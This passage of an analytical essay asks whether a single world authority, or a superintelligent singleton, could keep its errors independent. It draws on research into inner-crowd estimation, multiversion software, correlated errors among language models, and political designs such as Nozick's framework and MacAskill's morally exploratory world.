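March illustrated a related danger with a simulation of an organisation. Its members gradually adopted the official view, while the official view shifted toward the beliefs of members whose beliefs were more accurate than it was. When members adopted the official view quickly, it ended up less accurate, because they gave up unusual but correct beliefs before it could incorporate them. Moderate staff turnover helped because newcomers, although they knew less on average than the people they replaced, were more likely to know something different.

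March's argument applies to states as well as to a singleton, so separate states will also drift toward exploitation. But they start from different methods and may settle on different ones, and a state that stagnates can later copy a neighbour. A world civil service would have to recruit from schools that it might oversee, so its recruits could already believe the official view. It could counter this by training people slowly and hiring from its least orthodox provinces, but that would make it less efficient in the short run.

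### What a planner would have reason to do

In most of these models, a planner could explore at least as well as separate societies. It could pay for trials that no single society would fund, pool the results, and assign policies to provinces at random. Random assignment makes it easier to tell whether a policy caused a good outcome, and accidental experiments by separate states rarely isolate a policy's effect as well.

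The planner's main reason to do all this is that it governs everyone who would benefit, but the strength of that reason depends on how much it cares about the future. In the earlier example, the planner continued until p fell to one-twelfth because it counted the gains to ten societies and discounted them at 5 per cent a year. If the official in charge discounted them at 50 per cent a year, the equation would become 1 − 2p = 0.05p × 2 × 10 = p, and the official would stop when p fell to one-third. A single society that counted only its own benefit and discounted it at 5 per cent would stop at the same point, so the tenfold higher discount rate cancels the extra incentive that comes from governing ten societies. An official who expected to leave office in about two years, and cared nothing for what happened afterwards, would be roughly this impatient.

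Officials also have political reasons to choose the wrong experiments. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, argue that central politicians may run more risky experiments than would be best for society, because they can place them in districts outside their own coalition, whose voters they don't need. A planner could therefore experiment too much in the provinces that lack power and too little everywhere else. Its results would also be less useful, since a policy that failed in a neglected province might have worked in a favoured one.

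Rivalry gives separate states some reason to try new things even if their officials are impatient, because a government that falls behind may lose trade, talented people or a war. A singleton's officials would face elections or internal critics at most, and could stay in power while missing discoveries that no other government existed to make. They might still explore out of curiosity, public spirit or constitutional duty, but they would need a motive like these to keep an unpromising experiment going.

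## Whether one decision-maker can make its own errors independent

Suppose a singleton's officials do have such a motive, and they give each of a hundred provinces a different policy. The provinces may farm, teach and heal in different ways, but one authority chose all those ways and will judge them all. Its mistakes could therefore affect every experiment.

### Five things the experiments would share

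An authority that experiments on its own provinces supplies at least five things on which every trial depends:

- *Goals.* If the authority wants the wrong outcome, each province will look for a different way of reaching it.
- *Evidence.* The provinces may rely on the same surveys, laboratories and history, including whatever these left out.
- *The method of generating options.* Somebody has to draw up the list of policies to try. No province will test an idea that the planners can't imagine or won't allow.
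- *The evaluator.* This is whoever or whatever judges which experiments succeeded and decides what follows.
- *The power to stop a trial.* An office that can end one experiment can usually end them all, perhaps in a panic or to save money.

Varying one of these does not protect against errors in the other four. For example, keeping the water additive out of ten provinces won't reveal that it causes infertility if the evaluator counts only cases of disease or a minister stops the trial too early.

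Suppose each of the five components has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal mistake. A singleton that varies none of them has a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one fatal mistake. If it varies its options so well that no mistake in them can reach everybody, the chance falls only to 3.9 per cent. Even if it does the same for four of the five, a 1 per cent chance remains. These figures are invented, but whatever the real ones are, the total risk can't fall below the risk from the components that a singleton leaves uniform.

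Separate societies also share some of these things, especially evidence, but they are much less likely to share all five. The country that refused the additive out of spite had the same trial results as everyone else, but it had its own goal, and no other country's minister could overrule it.

Nobody has tested how independent a world authority could make its own errors, but psychologists have tested this in individuals, and engineers have tested it in programs and AI systems.

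### The crowd within one mind

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions about percentages, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked the same questions again without warning, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and a second guess three weeks later gave about a third.

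Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to make people's second guesses differ more from their first. They asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, then asked some of them to assume their first answer was wrong, consider why, and estimate again. The British Psychological Society reports that, for this group, the average of the two guesses was 4.1 per cent more accurate than the first guess alone. For people who simply guessed twice, the gain was 0.3 per cent.

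White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, doubt that the special instructions helped. People who simply guessed again often repeated their first answer, which affected the measure of accuracy Herzog and Hertwig used. With measures that repetition didn't affect, the difference between the two groups disappeared. White and Antonakis suggest that people may have some sense of when they can't improve on an answer. Herzog and Hertwig's reply (2013) cites them among those who have found that averaging one person's guesses increases accuracy, so the dispute is about the instructions.

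The largest test used 1.2 million guesses made at a Dutch casino chain. In each of three years, visitors estimated how many small objects were in a giant champagne glass, and the closest guesses shared €100,000. Many people entered more than once. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, calculated that the average of an unlimited number of guesses by one person would be about as accurate as the average of single guesses by 1.6 to 2.1 people.

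Their model explains why the gain is so small. It divides the error of each guess into three parts:

error = shared bias + personal bias + noise

The shared bias is the same for everybody. Personal bias differs between people but stays the same across one person's guesses, and noise varies from guess to guess. Let personal bias have variance b and noise have variance v. Leaving the shared bias aside, endless guesses from one person cancel the noise but leave an expected squared error of b. Single guesses from T people leave (b + v)/T. Setting these equal gives:

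T = 1 + v/b

When van Dolder and van den Assem averaged each person's guesses in random order, to remove the effect of learning, they found that T was about 1.5, so personal bias varied about twice as much as noise.

Delay helped by making a person's guesses less correlated. The correlation between the first two was above 0.8 when the person made both at the same time, and about 0.5 when several weeks passed between them. With typical gaps of more than six days, the average of endless guesses from one person would be about as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1.9 to 2.5 people. However, players chose their own timing, and van Dolder and van den Assem note that a pre-registered replication of the earlier work found no benefit from delay.

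Asking more people doesn't remove the shared bias either. Each year, people tended to misjudge the container in the same direction. Despite hundreds of thousands of entries, the typical guess, measured by the geometric mean, was 19 per cent too low in the first year, 32 per cent too low in the second and 86 per cent too high in the third.

A singleton can consult anyone it governs, so it isn't limited to one mind. These results apply to whatever part of its procedure the same people carry out each time. If one council reviews its own decision every ten years, it may catch a hasty judgement, but it will probably repeat a mistake that comes from its usual way of thinking. Having a council with different members review the decision would usually help more.

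### Appointed dissenters

An organisation that wants disagreement can appoint a devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an appointed critic works as well as one who sincerely disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people also favoured a low award. A third person agreed with them in some groups and argued for a high award in others. Some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The experimenters had written all the arguments in advance, and the two kinds of dissenter used identical ones.

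When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for what they already believed. In a later study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, and varied whether participants knew the advocate's real opinion and whether it matched the position the advocate argued. The sincere dissenter helped more than any version of the advocate. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending.

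The experiments measured how people thought, not whether they reached the right answer, and a short laboratory discussion is very different from decades of government. Still, they give some reason to doubt that a singleton could make its evaluator more open-minded by setting up a Ministry of Opposition. The ministry's staff might make every argument a foreign critic would make, but their colleagues would know that disagreeing was their job and might be less open to the arguments as a result.

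The results matter much less for experiments in which provinces act differently. If the singleton orders a province to leave its water untreated, the people there will stay fertile whether or not their governor believes in the policy. The governor's belief does affect how long the province would leave its water untreated, because a governor who is only following orders will treat the water as soon as the orders change.

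### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers who need very reliable software sometimes have several teams write the same program separately. The computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently and each fails on one input in a thousand, two particular versions will both fail on one input in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

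Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99 per cent of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed. A later analysis found that some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

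Groups of three programs that decided by majority vote still failed many times less often, on average, than single programs, but much more often than they would have if the programs had failed independently.

### Why separate work fails together

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 how this could happen even if the programmers had no contact with one another. Some inputs are harder than others. Let d(x), the difficulty of input x, be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it. The average of d(x) over all inputs is p, the failure rate of a typical program.

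Now take two programs by separate teams. On any given input their failures are independent, so the chance that both fail is d(x)². Over all inputs, the chance is the average of d(x)². The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives:

chance that both fail = p² + variance of d(x)

If failures were independent across all inputs, the chance would be p². The chance of coincident failure therefore exceeds p² by the variance of difficulty, so the two are equal only if every input is equally hard.

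Suppose programs fail 10 per cent of the time on a hard tenth of inputs and never on the rest. A typical program then fails on 1 per cent of all inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01 per cent. But both can fail only on the hard tenth, where they do so 1 per cent of the time, so they fail together on 0.1 per cent of all inputs, ten times the rate expected under independence. For three programs the ratio is a hundred, and for ten it is a billion.

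Each extra program in this example still makes total failure ten times less likely. If instead every program always failed on the same 1 per cent of inputs, a typical program would have the same failure rate as in the example, but extra programs would give no protection. The benefit of extra programs therefore depends on whether the hardest problems are merely hard or are impossible for everybody who works in a certain way.

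The same reasoning applies to separate societies, so a plural world has this problem too. The additive is a very hard input. Any government that ran the usual trials would have approved it, and a thousand governments running them separately would have done little better.

### Different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams drew on the same range of methods. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller asked what would happen if the teams had to use deliberately different ones, such as different programming languages or algorithms. An input that is hard for one method may then be easy for another. If the methods are A and B, with average failure rates p and q, the result becomes:

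chance that both fail = pq + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two programs written by different methods can fail together even less often than independent programs would. In the table, each method has trouble with a tenth of all inputs, as in the earlier example, and fails on those 10 per cent of the time.

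| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both fail |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.1% of inputs |
| Half | 0.05% |
| A tenth, as chance would produce | 0.01% |
| None | Never |

One of the best arguments for a singleton that varies itself is that a planner could require every province to use a different method. Separate societies usually don't coordinate to be different, and the American seed companies of 1970 all had reason to adopt the same method. Suppose two provinces would fail together equally often whether both used method A or both used method B. Then they can't fail together more often if one uses A and the other uses B.

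It is hard to know which methods fail on different problems. An engineer can estimate this from millions of test inputs, but a world authority has few past catastrophes to learn from and would have to guess. The teams also all worked from one specification. If it had described the wrong missiles, 27 programs that implemented it correctly would all have made the same wrong decision. In a singleton, the goals and the evaluator are the shared specification.

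### Copies of one machine

A superintelligent machine, one of Bostrom's examples of a possible singleton, could create internal disagreement more easily than any government. It could copy itself, give the copies different instructions and let them argue. Today's AI systems are far from being singletons, but researchers can count their mistakes.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 language models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. The models were of a kind anyone can download and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test any of the leading commercial systems and turned off extended reasoning.

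Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7 per cent. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent. The correlation between the errors of two answers from the same model was 0.906, so by the effective-number formula, 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

The 30 copies did not influence one another. Their answers to any single question varied independently, but around the wrong number. Some questions were harder than others for every copy, which is the pattern Eckhardt and Lee described.

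Fortuna and Bertalanič then tried to create more useful differences:

- *More randomness.* Language models have a setting, called temperature, that controls how randomly they choose words. Raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 made answers about four times as spread out but changed a team's error by only about 1 per cent.
- *Debate.* After models had seen their teammates' answers and revised their own twice, disagreement fell by 93 per cent. The error that all the copies shared did not change. Models that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much.
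- *Different instructions.* Giving each agent its own way of breaking a problem down reduced error by 4.6 per cent, but this result was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.
- *Different models.* Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6 per cent compared with teams made of copies. No mixture significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model.

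The temperature experiment suggests that a planner can be misled if it measures its variety by how much its provinces disagree, because random differences between provinces may do very little about a mistake they share. This matters less when the aim is for at least one province to escape the mistake, as in the bet-hedging of desert plants. Even then, the differences have to be large enough for some provinces to avoid it.

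### Machines from different makers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used more than 350 models to test whether models from different companies make more varied mistakes, as might be expected when separate teams build them. In one of their datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random.

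Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. They tested models from 2024 and earlier, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. If the trend has continued, newer models make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them. In a world that relied on these models, fewer mistakes would reduce the risk of a shared failure, but the growing similarity would increase it.

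Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use such models to choose which applicants to interview, with each employer interviewing its top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked the applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the models' agreement was not all error.

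Language models' errors are also correlated when they make forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. At that level, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and in the middle of that range, three people are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones.

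The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but removing the questions where this seemed likely left the correlation at 0.78. A more serious problem is that the measure can make forecasters' errors look correlated just because they know little. Two people who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they worked independently. Part of the correlation therefore comes from the questions rather than from anything specific to the models.

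Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had absorbed the models' mistakes after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and found no clear evidence that they had. The test would probably have missed a small effect.

### Voting and acting separately

In Hedden and Raghavan's simulation, averaging many firms' scores worked better than using the scores separately, partly because the simulation assumed that the firms' errors were independent. Votes among real AI models show how much the improvement depends on that assumption.

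*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and several weaker ones, on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 per cent correctly. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, better than 11 of the models but worse than the top four. If the models had had the same accuracies but independent errors, the vote would have scored about 98 per cent. Instead, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

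Manrique and colleagues conclude that better individual models or better sources would help more than consensus. That is good advice for someone who needs one answer, but insurance against total ruin depends on whether all the models fail together. Suppose 15 provinces must act on each question, and a wrong answer ruins any province that acts on it. All 15 would be ruined on 48 of the 305 questions if they followed the models' majority answer, and on 29 if they followed the best model. If each province followed a different model, all would be ruined on only five questions, although the average province would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

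Using different models would therefore protect against total loss, but far less than using models with independent errors. If errors were independent, the chance that all 15 models would fail on a given question would be about one in three billion. The five questions that every model got wrong also show how shared failures arise. One depended on a document that nobody had given the models, so more variety among them would not have helped. In two others, the right answer was "both" or "none".

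Other tests have found that combining models can beat the best one. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and used a simple statistical method to weight each model based on 160 settled questions. The weighted forecasts did better than any single model on 94 later questions, though a prediction market was still much more accurate. A singleton could use this method for decisions that recur and soon show their results, but it would have no past results to set the weights for a danger that nobody had faced before.

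In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B the same search results and asked them to determine what had happened in 1,189 cases. Their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4 per cent of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model. When the models debated, accuracy fell to about 76 per cent, below any single model's. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models persuading the others.

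Disagreement was still useful as a warning. All three models agreed with high confidence in 47 per cent of cases, and in 97.9 per cent of those they were right. A singleton could use disagreement among its advisers to decide where to investigate further. But in the other 2.1 per cent of those cases all three were wrong, and their answers gave no sign of it.

The newest models in these studies, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the most capable, and the correlations of 0.77 and 0.906 come from older or much smaller models. These results show that separate development and repeated sampling have often failed to produce independent errors, but they are poor estimates of how alike future systems will be.

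### Alike compared with what

All these figures depend on what the researchers counted as independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used, but allowed for some questions being harder than others. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. Models that seemed to be copying one another might have agreed because the same questions were hard for all of them.

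The choice of models also affects the result. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models no longer appeared correlated, because the analysis treated any question they all got wrong as hard. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies, some of which answered those questions correctly. Similarity is therefore hardest to detect when all the models in the sample are similar. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

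This is a strong objection to the claim that AI systems are more alike than they should be, but it does much less to reassure anyone who relies on several systems to guard against error. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, differences in difficulty alone make programs fail together far more often than independence predicts. If one question in a hundred would lead every adviser to recommend something fatal, the danger is the same whether the advisers share a flaw or the question is hard.

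The objection does matter when comparing a singleton with a plural world. If a problem is hard for everybody, separate societies will fail on it too, so the singleton's failure is no reason to prefer them. If the problem is hard only for advisers who learned from the same sources, other societies might solve it. Nobody can tell these cases apart without outsiders who learned in some other way, and a singleton that had already trained everyone alike would have none.

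### New data and honest marking

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) prove results about when a single source of evidence can support several independent judgements. They consider a method that learns from one set of data and makes some random choices as it does so. Running the method again can avoid a mistake that comes from those choices, and under certain conditions the chance that every run makes the mistake falls exponentially with the number of runs. Further runs hardly help if the mistake comes from the data.

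If a medicine harms one person in a thousand, a trial with 1,000 participants has about a 37 per cent chance of including no one it harms. A hundred teams could then analyse the results without finding any sign of the harm. With 5,000 participants, the chance of including no one harmed falls to 0.7 per cent. Cohen and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no use of the original data can replace this additional evidence.

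A singleton could collect such evidence on a larger scale than any state. It might also divide its data among separate groups so that no single gap misled them all, though each group would then have less data. Neither step would have revealed the additive's harm, which could be detected only with time and an untreated population.

Somebody then has to judge the results. Researchers often save time by having one AI model mark the answers of others. When Kim and colleagues did this, each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. Its scores were especially inflated for models from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

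A singleton's evaluator could make both errors, passing experiments that shared its false beliefs and failing those that had escaped them.

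## Designs for one world order with many societies inside it

An evaluator that shares its provinces' mistakes does less harm if it cannot end their experiments. Several philosophers and essayists have designed political orders on roughly this principle, with a common layer that keeps the peace and many different societies beneath it. Their designs add detail to Bostrom's passing suggestion that a good singleton might maintain an internal ecology of societies, though most of the designers cared more about freedom or justice than about protecting against error.

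The water additive is a hard test for these designs. Suppose a world authority approves it and one province refuses. Ten years later, children in that province are still dying of diseases that treated water prevents. Officials at the centre believe, on good evidence, that the province is killing its own children, and the infertility caused by the additive will not appear for another twenty years. A design provides insurance only if some people are still drinking untreated water when the infertility appears.

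### Nozick's framework for utopia

In the final chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether one kind of life could be best for everyone on a long list of people, including Moses, Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Yogi Berra. He found the idea incredible, so he proposed a framework in which anyone may start a community and try to attract members, and anyone may leave. A community can be as strict as its members like. It may restrict books or require everyone to share their income equally, even though the framework imposes no such rules.

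Nozick thought the framework would be useful even if one kind of society were best for everybody, because people are too complicated for a planner to work out that society in advance. He called this kind of planning a *design device*. A *filter device* starts with many candidates and removes the bad ones, so it requires less knowledge. In his framework, people do the filtering by leaving or changing communities they dislike and copying the ones that flourish. They can also retry a rejected pattern when conditions change, which biological evolution cannot easily do. He added that variety among communities would be an advantage when conditions change, much as genetic variety is.

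A central authority would stop communities from invading one another, settle disputes they couldn't settle peacefully themselves, and enforce the right to leave. Residents would judge the results, so a community could continue as long as enough people wanted to live there, even if the authority disapproved of it.

However, residents can judge only what they can see, and they would see sick children long before they saw infertility elsewhere. If 5 per cent of the untreated province's people left each year and nobody replaced them, a population of 100,000 would fall to about 21,000 in thirty years. The difficulty of moving would slow this loss. Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that people may stay in a community only because leaving is too hard, so their staying doesn't prove that they think it best. That is a problem for Nozick's filter but useful for insurance, because reluctant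 residents keep alive a way of life that looks inferior for now, though they bear the burden of doing so.

Bader adds that Nozick's framework allows diversity without requiring it. If everybody came to want the same kind of community, a uniform society would be the right outcome by its standards. Nozick accepts that people would be "free to stagnate".

Nozick says little about what would restrain the central authority, because he has nothing special to add to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances. He wants the framework to stay voluntary permanently, but leaves its details open to improvement. He also admits that children raise difficult problems, since somebody has to make sure they learn about other ways of life, and their parents may object.

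### Archipelago

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gives the centre a larger role in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), published in Slate Star Codex Abridged. In his story, a wizard reveals a group of islands and offers a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Religious conservatives start one community, social-justice activists another, and free-market purists a third. People who want to lose weight start one that bans leaving open boxes of doughnuts at work.

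A united government, UniGov, sits above these communities, and they all support its army. UniGov prevents wars and stops communities from harming one another, for example through carbon emissions. It also lets each community decide how much outside media to admit. Anyone who wants to leave can go to a UniGov embassy and receive free passage, and UniGov destroys any community that uses coercion to keep people in.

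Alexander thinks free exit is not enough for children, who may be too young to know about it or too frightened to use it. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing and requires every child to attend a class in which a UniGov representative describes the other communities and explains how to reach them.

These rules are humane, but they would give UniGov two lawful reasons to act against the untreated province. Officials could call the untreated water child abuse or, if travellers carried disease to other islands, a harm to neighbours. UniGov would decide whether either reason applied, even if the residents might judge everything else about their community. The compulsory class could also spread an error, since a false belief about the additive in its syllabus would reach every child in the world. The right to keep out foreign media would help keep communities' mistakes independent,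 but it would also delay the news that people elsewhere had become infertile.

Alexander imagines that citizens of every community would be intensely proud of UniGov because it protects their differences. That pride could help restrain officials who wanted to suppress a community for their own advantage. It would do much less to protect the untreated province if most citizens agreed with the officials that its children were dying needlessly.

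### Gaus's open society

People can't easily compare the results of different societies if they disagree about what a better society would be. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus took up this problem in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He compares the search for a just society to a climb through rugged country, where height represents justice. People can judge societies similar to their own fairly well, but their judgement becomes less reliable as the differences grow. The title refers to the risk that a reformer who is certain about a distant peak will ask everyone to walk downhill toward it, giving up visible, nearby improvements for an ideal that may not exist.

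Many moral perspectives might help the search, because a route that looks like a dead end from one may look promising from another. Gaus draws here on Hong and Page's disputed work on diverse problem-solvers. But the solvers in their model all agree about which answers are better. If libertarians discover a society with much lower taxes, socialists may consider that society worse.

Gaus therefore gives up on a shared ideal. In the open society he defends, people live under common moral rules that each can accept for their own reasons, and they otherwise pursue different ideas of justice. This does not require a world government, though a world government could adopt it. Each group judges its own way of life and can continue it as long as the group keeps the common rules. People's refusal to treat one perspective as the final judge of all the others protects each group from any central authority.

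This protects better against mistaken goals than against false beliefs. Libertarians, socialists and Christians might each accept, for their own reasons, a rule that parents must give children safe water. If they all believed that the additive made water safe, their moral disagreements would not protect the untreated province.

### MacAskill's morally exploratory world

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warns that a single set of values could become dominant worldwide and remain so indefinitely. He hopes variety will show which values and institutions are better, so he proposes a *morally exploratory world*, arranged to make the better ones more likely to win out over time. Governments could create cities with their own laws, much as reform-era China tried market policies in a few places first. People would be free to argue and fairly free to migrate, and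 international rules might prevent any country from becoming large enough to dominate the rest.

Every society would share these freedoms and rules. Cultures would be judged mostly by whether people are persuaded by them or move to join them, because a culture can also spread through conquest or higher birth rates, and neither shows that it is morally better. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, MacAskill calls a similar aim *viatopia*, a state of the world from which society could steer itself toward a nearly ideal future without first knowing what that future is.

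MacAskill recognises that a world may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. A society that failed to persuade the others could in principle persist under those institutions, but only as long as their enforcers kept to the rules.

Exploration and insurance also have conflicting requirements. Exploration succeeds when societies converge on what has proved better. By the tenth year, the evidence would favour the additive so strongly that the untreated province might adopt it without any pressure from the centre. Insurance requires some societies to keep their own methods even after the evidence favours another.

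### The commitment problem

An authority that can stop any community from conquering its neighbours or imprisoning its members has to be stronger than all of them, so it is also strong enough to shut them down. It may promise not to, but nobody else can make it keep the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem.

The earlier comparison used f for the chance per decade that a uniform singleton makes a fatal error. If a singleton permits internal variation, the error destroys everyone only if no province escapes it. Suppose that some province always refuses the fatal policy and would survive if left alone. Let w be the chance that the centre, having made the error, forces every such province to adopt it. The risk of total loss is then:

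risk per decade = f × w

If f is 1 per cent and w is 5 per cent, the risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. But w has to describe what the centre does when it is badly wrong, and a false belief makes the people who reject it look dangerous to those who hold it. Officials might overrule dissenting provinces in only 5 per cent of ordinary disputes but in 60 per cent of cases where they had made a fatal mistake. The risk would then fall only to 0.6 per cent. A long record of tolerating unusual religions or tax systems would be weak evidence about w, because officials can tolerate those without believing that children will die as a result.

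The promise also has to last. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the centre withdraws permission, the province has a 74 per cent chance of staying untreated for the thirty years until the infertility appears. At 3 per cent a year, the chance is 40 per cent.

In his objection to Nozick's account, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas says that the state as it now exists has "a life, and interests, of its own." Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* replies that Nozick only has to show that an idealised state, limited to its proper functions, is consistent with his framework. That may be enough to defend Nozick's theory, but a world authority would be an actual state. In the case of the additive, concern for the children would be enough to make its officials break their promise, even if they had no selfish interests.

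### Restraining a centre that means well

A constitution could forbid the centre from closing any community that lets people leave. Without exceptions, this rule would protect even a community that tortured children too young to leave. An exception for monstrous practices would require somebody to decide which practices qualified, and those judges might share the beliefs of the centre's officials.

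Such judges would make many mistakes even if they were usually right. Suppose that two of 200 communities are monstrous, and that inspectors assess each community correctly 95 per cent of the time. On average they would close about two monstrous communities and ten harmless ones. A narrower exception would reduce the number of harmless communities closed. It might cover only acts that any observer could verify, such as killing people or locking up those who try to leave. The untreated province does neither. Its opponents could still argue that withholding safe water amounts to killing, but they would have to stretch the exception's wording.

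Constitutional limits also depend on politicians respecting them when doing so is inconvenient. In the Cato Institute essay, Somin describes American support for federalism as "fair weather", because parties often abandon it when it obstructs their immediate aims. A campaign to save dying children would put far more pressure on a constitution than an ordinary party dispute would.

Dividing the centre's powers would help if the people who held them disagreed. Suppose three chambers must all consent before the centre closes a community, and each has a 20 per cent chance of consenting. If they decide independently, the chance that all three consent is 0.8 per cent. If half of each chamber's 20 per cent comes from a belief that all three share, the chance is at least 10 per cent. In the case of the additive, nearly every educated person would share the relevant belief.

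A chamber that represented the communities would be more useful, because its members could oppose a closure without doubting that the additive was safe. Delegates from a strict religious colony might think the untreated province foolish and still vote to protect it, for fear that the centre would close their own schools next. Because they would be voting on their interests, they could protect the province even if every delegate accepted the same factual error. A serious drawback is that the same delegates might protect a community that really was monstrous. The chamber would also fail to protect anyone if the centre ignored its vote, unless the communities had enough force to resist, in which case the centre would no longer be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

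Another approach is to make closure difficult, for example by requiring the centre to pay heavy compensation or wait many years. These requirements deter officials who act for convenience, but they have much less effect on people who believe they are preventing an atrocity. If they are 90 per cent sure that 10,000 children will otherwise die, they expect a closure to save 9,000 lives. Any compensation high enough to stop them would also stop them from ending a real massacre of the same size. A ten-year delay might let a panic pass, but it would not reveal the additive's harm, and a thirty-year delay would be intolerable where children really were being tortured.

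The centre could instead offer treated water or free passage to any family in the province that wanted it. Well-meaning officials could then help without closing the province, while respecting the residents' choices. Some children would still die because their parents refused the offer. But as long as a few thousand people kept refusing, humanity would keep its insurance.

All these arrangements would leave the centre with one dangerous power, because it has to be able to stop a community from releasing something that could kill everybody, and it can't always wait for proof. Officials who wanted to close an unpopular community could claim, sincerely or not, that it posed such a danger. A community that did its research in secret would find that claim especially hard to rebut.

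### Whether a world government would decay

Restraints that work at first may weaken with age. In *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson observes that biospheres and industries with many competing firms keep adapting, while individual organisms, empires and large computer programs tend to decay.

A large computer program may begin as fairly separate parts. Programmers then add features and adapt it to new equipment, often haphazardly, until the parts depend on one another and every further change becomes more expensive. Reorganising the program restores some flexibility for a time, but its owners almost always eventually replace it with a new one. Legal systems also become more complicated and harder to change, though rulers occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and industries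 dominated by very few firms innovate less.

Hanson asks which kind of system a world government would resemble, but doesn't claim to know. Not all of his examples point to collapse. Research he cites suggests that a firm's chance of dying doesn't depend on its age, even though its growth slows. He later added a study of premodern states, which became more vulnerable as they aged.

Software and firms can also be replaced. A company can keep its old program running while it writes a new one, and a young firm can take customers from an old one. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that a world government, even a harmful one, could preserve itself more easily than other governments because it would face no outside threats. It might therefore keep decaying long after a state with rivals would have fallen.

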